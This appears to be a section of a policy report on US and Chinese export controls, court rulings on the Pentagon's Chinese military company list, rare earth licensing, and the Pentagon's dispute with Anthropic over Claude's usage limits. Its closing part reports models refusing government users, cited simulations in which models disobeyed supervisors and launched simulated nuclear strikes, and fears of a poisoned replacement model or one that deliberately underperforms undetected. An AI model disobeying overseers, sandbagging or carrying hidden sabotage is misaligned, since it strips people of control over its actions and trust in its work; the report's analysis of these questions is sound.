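| Huawei | SASAC, MIIT | 2019 |
| Sugon | MIIT, SASAC, PLA | 2019 |
| Yitu | SASAC, MIIT, SASTIND, PLA | 2019 |
| CloudWalk | SASAC, "Little Giant" status | 2020 |
| Inspur | MIIT, SASTIND, SASAC | 2023 |
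| Unitree | SASAC, "Little Giant" status | No |

Only three of these ten entries mention the PLA, and none names a product that the company sold to it. More than ten thousand promising small manufacturers hold "Little Giant" status from MIIT. The entries also cite "Single Champion" status, a similar award for companies that lead a narrow market, including for the solar panel maker Trina. The Pentagon may have better classified evidence, but the published reasons mostly describe a company's relations with its own government, which a Chinese company cannot easily end.

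That weakens the list as a deterrent. If the Pentagon listed companies for selling AI to the PLA, a company with American customers would have a reason to refuse such sales, and sB would fall. But if it lists them for ties to an industry ministry, refusing the sales does not keep a company off the list. Alibaba says it has no military ties and builds its products for retail, logistics and businesses. Even if true, this would not answer the reasons the Pentagon gave.

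DeepSeek is not on the June list, although PLA tenders mentioned it more often than any other model developer in Reuters' count. Zhipu is not on it either, although Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese armed forces. Commerce and the Pentagon apply different laws, and each lists companies that the other does not.

Until recently the Pentagon's list had few direct consequences. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. It also may not hire a contractor whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. The Department of Homeland Security has similar limits on its contracts, and the Department of Energy cannot give listed companies some kinds of funding.

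American businesses can still trade with a listed company. Holland & Knight (2026) warned its clients of indirect risks, including export rules on military users and the chance that the Treasury would add the company to a separate list that bars American investors. The Pentagon's label does not determine whether Commerce will treat a buyer as a military user. In principle, the Pentagon could therefore list Alibaba as a Chinese military company while Commerce licensed the sale of H200 chips to it.

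### What the courts decided

Chinese companies sued over their listings, and American courts ruled on several cases between August and October 2026. One case concerned WuXi AppTec, which tests and makes drugs for other companies and earned about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from American customers. The Pentagon had concluded that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi because an investment fund of AVIC, a state aircraft maker, held 5.32 per cent of it.

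The Pentagon mistook the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi AppTec for the fund's stake in the company. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the fund had put 5.32 per cent of its own money into WuXi's shares. By WuXi's calculation, those shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the company. A 5.32 per cent stake would have cost roughly $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's name includes the words "Military-Civilian Integration", but it had bought ordinary shares on the open market.

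The Pentagon's other evidence consisted of drug studies at hospitals linked to the PLA or to universities under SASTIND's supervision. Chinese records listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. Pharmaceutical companies had applied for most of the studies, and the University of Michigan had applied for one at a Peking University hospital. The judge remarked that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

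American courts usually defer heavily to the government on national security. Even with that deference, the judge thought WuXi was likely to win, and on 7 August blocked the listing while the case continues. The listing had already begun to hurt WuXi. Within ten days of its publication, customers were asking questions, and several soon paused or cancelled work, some to protect their government funding.

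A week later an appeals court gave DJI, which has been on the list since October 2022, a narrower victory. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted the Pentagon's finding that DJI received state assistance through its technology centre status. DJI argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status and were not on the list, but the court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. However, the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and a lower court had supplied reasons of its own. The appeals court therefore sent the case back, and DJI stays on the list while the lower court decides whether the classified evidence is good enough.

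The most important ruling for future listings came on 18 August and concerned Hesai, which makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon had relisted the company without warning. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the government must notify a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The Pentagon objected that companies might use the time to hide their ties to Beijing. The court found that the Pentagon had not specifically explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion, would do so.

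DJI had also complained about the lack of notice, and lost on that point. It argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, a hard claim to sustain when it sold most of the world's consumer drones. Hesai argued that the listing automatically barred it from government contracts, and the court agreed that this bar, together with the damage to its reputation, entitled it to a hearing. The label affects companies unevenly. It drove away WuXi customers within weeks, because many of them depend on federal money, while DJI remained the market leader after years on the list. A listing hurts a company in proportion to its reliance on American public funds, which has little to do with its value to the PLA.

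Alibaba has so far won court relief from a side effect of its listing, a lobbying ban. After the ban took effect, all of its Washington lobbyists dropped it as a client, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). A judge granted Alibaba temporary relief in July and a preliminary injunction on 26 October (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba is still on the list and is suing to be removed.

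These judges required accurate evidence, reasons that a court can examine and a chance for companies to respond. None ruled that the definition of a Chinese military company was too broad, so the Pentagon can meet these requirements and list the same companies again. It had already relisted DJI in June with several new reasons, which the appeals court had not yet examined. The rulings will make listing slower, which could help the small software suppliers that the PLA deals with most, since they are easy to replace.

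### The Entity List and the 50 per cent rule

The Entity List has more force because exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation some or all American products, and the Commerce Department usually refuses. Companies can also be listed for conduct unrelated to the armed forces. The department added SenseTime, Yitu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, though iFlytek has since sold AI to the PLA.

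The list had a well-known gap. It covered only the organisations Commerce had named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary that was legally separate, or set up a new one. On 30 September 2025 Commerce closed the gap with what exporters call the affiliates rule, which puts any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations under the same restrictions as its owners.

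The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a chip designer and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers the designer because their combined stake is 55 per cent. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of a factory, the rule covers the factory, although the listed company's economic share in it is only 30 per cent. If the listed company owns 40 per cent of the holding company, the rule does not cover the factory, even if the holding company owns all of it.

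This test is much clearer than "close formal or informal association". Exporters can apply it without guessing what officials think, and it does not treat a 0.001 per cent holding as control. But clear tests are easier to get round. A listed owner can sell down to 49 per cent and keep its influence through contracts or friendly shareholders. Exporters also have to trace the owners of every customer. If they know that a listed organisation has a stake but not how large it is, they must find out or get a licence. As with the computer sales of the 1990s, the government was asking companies to find out things that Chinese customers had reason to hide.

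The rule was in force for about six weeks. Beijing objected strongly and announced broad new limits on rare earth exports that October. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. Commerce's suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026.

Commerce extended the rule's suspension again, until 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On the same day, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of an April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 American organisations. That extension also lasts two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026), and the ministry linked it to the latest trade talks. Chinese exporters still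 have to apply for a licence for each sale to those organisations.

Commerce gave no security reason for the extension in its notice. If subsidiaries of listed companies were passing American technology to the PLA in September 2025, the trade talks have done nothing to stop them. The delay matters less for the most advanced AI chips, because licensing for those already covers all of China and, since November 2026, much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It matters more for ordinary electronics, software and machine tools, where the Entity List has most of its effect. Until January, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can still buy many of these without a licence.

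## China's rare earth licences: civilian buyers and foreign armed forces

The rare earth limits that Beijing suspended in return for Washington suspending the affiliates rule also separate civilian buyers from armed forces. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides who counts as civilian, and carmakers in Europe and America must prove they qualify.

### The same metals in cars, chip factories and missiles

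Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use mostly in small quantities, above all in permanent magnets. The strongest magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic at the temperatures inside a car motor. Samarium-cobalt magnets withstand still more heat, so they are useful in missiles and aircraft. A magnet maker can sell the same material to an electric car company and an arms manufacturer.

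The AI industry depends on rare earths mostly through its factories and equipment. Chipmakers coat silicon wafers with atoms knocked off a piece of metal called a target, and some targets contain rare earths. The machines that print circuits onto wafers use strong rare earth magnets, as do hard drives and many data centre cooling fans. When MOFCOM announced in October 2025 that it would control some foreign-made goods, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced of these printing machines, prepared for disruption and lobbied for alternatives, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

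China mines about 60 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines 91 per cent, according to Caixin's *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that the EU buys 98 per cent of its rare earth magnets from China.

### What needs a licence

China's first rule of this kind, issued by MOFCOM in December 2024, banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users or for military uses. A second clause banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond to any American buyer. That clause did not separate civilian from military buyers, and the American chip rules treat China in much the same way.

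On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, China introduced the rule that disrupted car factories. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) requires exporters to get a licence to send seven rare earths anywhere in the world: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It also covers their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. The ministry said the rule was meant to "safeguard national security and interests and fulfill international obligations such as non-proliferation". It later exempted electronic components and products made from the magnets, according to a table by the law firm Pillsbury, so a finished hard drive can leave China without a licence, although its magnet would need one if exported separately.

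On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM extended its controls to five more rare earths and to the technology for mining, refining and magnet making. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would also need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, targets and parts made outside China if the listed Chinese rare earths in them made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For example, a German company selling a €500 motor to an American customer would need Beijing's permission if the Chinese dysprosium in its magnets was worth 50 cents.

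The October notice sorted applications by user and purpose. MOFCOM would in principle refuse:

- foreign military users
- companies on China's control lists and their subsidiaries owned 50 per cent or more, a threshold that Washington had introduced for its own list less than two weeks earlier
- anything for "military use or for improving potential military capabilities"

Officials would decide case by case on licence applications for rare earths used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, to develop or make memory chips with 256 or more layers, or to research AI "with potential military uses". Nanometre figures label generations of chipmaking, and the 14-nanometre threshold covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops as well as every leading AI chip. Almost any capable AI model has potential military uses. The ministry could therefore have questioned nearly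 any advanced chip factory or AI laboratory that needed these materials, although it did not propose to refuse them automatically. Emergency medical and disaster relief shipments needed no licence but had to be reported afterwards.

### The Busan truce

Trump responded the next day by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and export controls on critical software. After he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later, China suspended its October measures for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

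China also agreed to issue general licences, year-long permits that cover repeated shipments to one customer. The April system had required a separate application for each export. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But the April rule stayed in force, and Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals* pointed out that the Chinese ministry's statement differed from the American one. China issued the first general licences in December 2025. JL Mag, a magnet maker, got them for nearly all of its clients, according to The Financial Express, and Ford said its Chinese supplier had one.

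The two governments extended the truce for two months in November 2026, leaving the rules as follows.

| Chinese rule | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | All dual-use goods for American military users or uses | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for any American buyer | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
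| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets, for all countries | In force, with general licences for some buyers |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, technology, and foreign goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China has bargained over the clauses that hurt civilian industry but has kept the military ban throughout. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the ban was still in place when MOFCOM extended the second clause's suspension on 24 November. On paper, this separates civilian from military trade more clearly than any American rule covered so far.

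### Proving that a magnet is for a car

The Chinese supplier applies for the licence, but most of the evidence must come from its foreign customer. Advanced Magnets' *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items* lists the required documents: an application form, proof of the applicant's identity, the contract, a technical description, a certificate naming the end user and end use, and an introduction to the importer and end user. Magnets without samarium or heavy rare earths do not need a licence.

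Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, found that incomplete or inconsistent documents were among the most frequent causes of delay. In April 2025, China refused several requests from Magnet Applications, a British company, for lack of end-user verification. The company won several approvals after it began sending photographs of magnets in production, details of their final use and information about its customers, according to DatamarNews' *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*. Its product manager advised customers to leave trade secrets out of their submissions.

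China's rare earth licences create Vaynman and Volpe's disclosure problem in ordinary trade. A buyer that proves its magnets go into car motors also tells the Chinese government who its customers are and what they are making. In a European Chamber of Commerce survey, 11 per cent of companies worried about revealing sensitive intellectual property, according to Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks*. An arms supplier filling in the same form would partly reveal who makes the parts for which weapon.

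The paperwork is also weak evidence about the future. A photograph of a magnet going into a motor doesn't show who will buy the motor a year later. Governments can police magnets more easily than chips in one respect, because a data centre can switch a chip from video recommendations to weapons research in minutes, whereas someone would have to take a car apart to move its magnets into a missile. Dysprosium oxide, the powder from which refiners make the metal, lacks this advantage because nobody can tell from the powder where it will end up.

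### Companies that sell to both

A system that approves companies as a whole works poorly for the many industrial companies with both civilian and military customers. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that China planned a "validated end-user" system, which would give faster approval to companies with no ties to American defence contractors. The United States has run a programme of the same name for trusted buyers in China since 2007. *China moves to shield rare earths from US military use* describes the plan as a way for Xi to keep his promise to Trump while still restricting companies linked to the American military. Aerospace and car companies with both civilian and military contracts would have trouble qualifying, according to investingLive (2025).

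In February 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) put 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list because it could not verify their end users. One was Subaru, which makes family cars and also builds helicopters for Japan's armed forces. Exporters cannot use general licences to supply companies on the list. A ban on military sales would have cut off materials only for Subaru's aircraft business, but the listing also slows supplies to its car factories.

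A company could keep two supply chains, using Chinese magnets in its cars and others in its military products. But few producers outside China can supply heat-resistant magnets, and those that can are likely to charge more. From 1 January 2027, the United States will ban Pentagon contractors from using Chinese critical minerals, so both governments will officially oppose using them in American weapons. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet citing Bloomberg, reports in *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026) that the Pentagon has already told contractors it will issue a waiver. The Pentagon would hardly need one if its contractors had found other suppliers, which suggests that Chinese minerals still reach American arms makers despite Beijing's own ban.

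### Shortages

Chinese exports of rare earth magnets fell below 1,750 tonnes in May 2025, the month after the licences began. By October they had recovered to 5,473 tonnes, 15.8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China Eases Rare Earth Curbs With First Export Licenses* (2025). Most of that recovery came before Trump and Xi met at the end of October. Tom's Hardware reported that exports for the year to date were 45,290 tonnes, only 5.2 per cent below the previous year.

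The small annual decline understates the harm. The totals include many magnets that never needed a licence, and a car factory that runs out of one magnet in May cannot recover the lost production with a delivery in October. Parts of the car industry's supply chain came to a halt. The price of dysprosium outside China roughly tripled in the month after the April rule, while buyers inside the country paid far less.

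European companies had obtained 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for by September 2025, according to a European Chamber survey reported in Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). Companies having trouble getting licences may have been more likely to respond, and some applications were probably still pending. MOFCOM maintained that it promptly approved every compliant application for civilian use. Both the survey result and this claim could be true if officials treated most applications as incomplete. In a later survey, 40 per cent of respondents said approvals took longer than the promised 45 days.

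Rare earth shortages depend on politics as well as licensing paperwork. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Beijing was accusing Tokyo of "remilitarization" at the time. On 6 November 2026 Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told China's vice premier that China must deliver the rare earths it had promised at Busan, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

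### Non-proliferation or coercion

MOFCOM defends the licences as ordinary practice, since every large trading country restricts dual-use goods. According to Shanghai Metals Market, the ministry said foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on for military use. It also said that "China's export controls are not export bans". It accused Washington of a double standard, since the American control list covers more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900, and some American rules apply to foreign goods with any American content. MOFCOM complained that in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid in September 2025, the United States had listed more Chinese organisations and introduced the affiliates rule, which it said affected thousands of companies.

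Greer called the October rules economic coercion against every country in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found that they covered a wide range of commercial goods without reference to any security use. The timing supports this objection too. Beijing suspended the controls in return for lower US tariffs, which did not make terbium any less useful to foreign armies. In October 2026 the ministry made the licences part of a trade negotiation by linking rare earth licences for Europe to European licences for Chinese companies.

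The same test counts against the United States, which suspended its affiliates rule on similar terms and now collects a charge on chip sales it once refused on security grounds. The European Chamber (2026) concluded that first Washington and then Beijing had turned export controls into trade weapons. European companies were harmed by a dispute they had not started. The December 2024 clause against American military users is China's best evidence that it also has a security aim, because the clause has never been part of a deal.

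### Retaliation in a different market

The affiliates rule was meant to keep American technology from organisations Washington considered dangerous, but China's reply threatened Ford and Volkswagen. The civilian economy was the easier target because it uses most of the magnets. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* puts the American share of China's monthly magnet exports at about 10 per cent, with very little of that going directly to military use. An army that needs a few tonnes can pay a high price or draw on a stockpile, but a car factory with thin margins may not be able to.

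Retaliation can cancel the benefit of a well-designed control. In the earlier worked example, a control aimed at B's military gain raised country A's payoff from −1.8 to 1.2. Suppose B responds by withholding materials that A's industry needs, and A's remaining gain from trade falls from 2 to 0. A loses those 2 points and the military benefit it drew from them, worth 0.8 (2 × 0.2 × 2). Its payoff falls to −1.6, close to the −1.8 it had before the control. A's manufacturers would also press it to give up the control, as Washington gave up the affiliates rule. A government that restricts more companies gives its rival more reason to retaliate, and the rival will do so in the market where it is strongest.

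Beijing has also retaliated more narrowly. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list, MOFCOM barred ten American companies from receiving Chinese dual-use goods and explicitly linked the two decisions, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The order also forbids anyone in the world to pass such goods to them. Eight were drone, robotics, aerospace or defence companies. The other two were MP Materials, which operates the only major American rare earth mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory. Barring those two makes it harder for the United States to replace Chinese supplies, for carmakers as well as the Pentagon. A month later China barred 14 European companies, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

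The controls also weakened China's hold on the market. A third of the affected European companies were moving their purchases elsewhere by April 2026. The shift depends on refineries and magnet factories that take years to build, and USA Rare Earth does not expect to begin production at its Oklahoma factory until 2028.

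## Commercial models in the US armed forces and the dispute with Anthropic

When China retaliated for the Pentagon's list in June 2026, it did not name any developers of AI models, although the American armed forces had been using commercial models for two years by then. China's army also uses commercial models, which it gets through contracts and published weights.

### How commercial models reached the Pentagon

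Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, pointed out that AI differs from other military technologies because industry pays for most of it and builds it for civilian uses. The Pentagon is therefore one customer among many. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracts, which tend to have fixed requirements and rules unfamiliar to commercial companies.

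Several developers that had banned military work later relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on developing weapons. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how defence contractors such as Anduril and Lockheed Martin also formed partnerships with AI companies.

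In 2024 the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the government's purchasing agency arranged to offer Claude to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

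OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling that summer. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini. In the earlier worked example, these agreements raise sA, the share of America's commercial gain that becomes military strength.

### The demand for all lawful uses

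Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon under a usage policy, a contract term listing what the customer may not do. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon.

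In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

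Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon did not want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported.

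The Pentagon refused to promise in a contract not to do two things that it said it did not want to do. Anthropic insisted on the promise, although it had no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. The dispute was about who would decide whether the Pentagon could do these things if it later changed its mind.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of Pentagon work, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26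 February.

### The government's response

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline expired, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the armed forces could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

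OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also kept its own technical safeguards on the system. Amodei described this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. The two companies' stated limits sounded alike, but OpenAI's would change if the government changed the law or Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic's would not have.

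Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo, dated the day before, in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

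More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so on that estimate the threatened loss was at least twenty times larger. Anthropic made this estimate while arguing its own case, but the government did not rebut it in court. The American government was putting pressure on a military supplier through its civilian customers, much as China had put pressure on Washington through carmakers in the rare earth dispute.

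Other officials kept working with the company. In April Anthropic briefed them on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. In June the government separately restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under each to a different court. The laws define a supply chain risk differently.

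| | Section 3252 (defence law) | Section 4713 (federal purchasing law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
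| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do what Michael feared in his memo. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and instead argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" replacement model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

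The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) drew on some of the same events and reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas operation. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), he thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design a model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. On speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, regardless of what the company had said about regulating AI.

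Lin's more detailed account makes these incidents look less serious. Some of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over an operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic had obstructed the armed forces, but they do not settle whether it might refuse something in future, the risk that persuaded the Washington majority.

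The definitions partly explain why the rulings differ. A supplier that openly insists on limits is hard to call an adversary, but it is a "person" and might, in a broad sense, "manipulate" its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms, although the record of Congress's debates suggests that lawmakers had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

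Anthropic's process also differed from Hesai's. A month earlier, the same appeals court had ruled that the Pentagon must warn Hesai, a Chinese company, before listing it. Section 4713 lets officials act first and give notice afterwards in urgent national security cases. Anthropic (2026) told the court that a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March. The majority concluded that the notice was prompt and the later chance to reply was fair.

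On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

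For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors may still use it for other customers, because Lin struck down Hegseth's wider order. Together, the two rulings separate military from commercial business more cleanly than either the Pentagon or Anthropic intended. Their effect depends on contractors keeping the two kinds of work apart, which is difficult when the same engineers write software for both.

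### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that military limits should be set democratically. Congress and the courts decide which military actions are lawful, and voters can remove the president, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier added its own limits, a commander using several models would have to follow several private codes of conduct, any of which a company could revise. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No army could plan around such a requirement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

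Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks unsafe or wrong, and that it knows its product's faults better than the buyer does. Experiments reviewed in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* give some support to its concern about reliability. In one, five off-the-shelf models ran imaginary countries, and all of them escalated conflicts early on. In a later study of twelve models, some disobeyed their supervisors and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and playing a head of state is different from steering a drone, but the results show that a model can behave badly in ways nobody asked for. Restricting a model to "lawful" uses is also a weak limit where legislators have not yet addressed a technology, such as AI that assembles scattered public records into a file on every citizen.

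The two arguments conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could buy elsewhere, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, each side would have kept the right it was defending. The difficulty for the government is that very few companies make frontier models. If they all insisted on the same limits, they would together hold the veto that Hegseth objected to. That was not a pressing danger in February, since OpenAI signed the same day.

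The Pentagon's position is harder to dismiss during an armed conflict. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's reasoning supports letting officials replace a supplier quickly, but it does much less to justify banning the supplier's unrelated business.

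### What a contract can enforce

Anthropic could not have enforced its usage policy. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit". The company supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot see the prompts that military users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring system that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an officer used Claude for something the contract forbade, the company would learn of it only if somebody told it.

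Anthropic could ask questions, but in his memo Michael listed its executive's question about the overseas operation among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. If a seller can check a limit only by asking, and the buyer treats asking as hostile, the limit depends entirely on the buyer's good faith. Meta was in the same position when Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, except that it had no contract with them and could not threaten to stop supplying them.

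That threat is the supplier's main source of power. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which it can decline to deliver. An army that wants the best model depends on its supplier again with each generation. This dependence explains why the government's fear shifted from sabotage during an operation to a poisoned replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Testing should catch a model that openly refuses orders, but it is less certain to catch one that deliberately does a task slightly badly. The same is true of every supplier's models.

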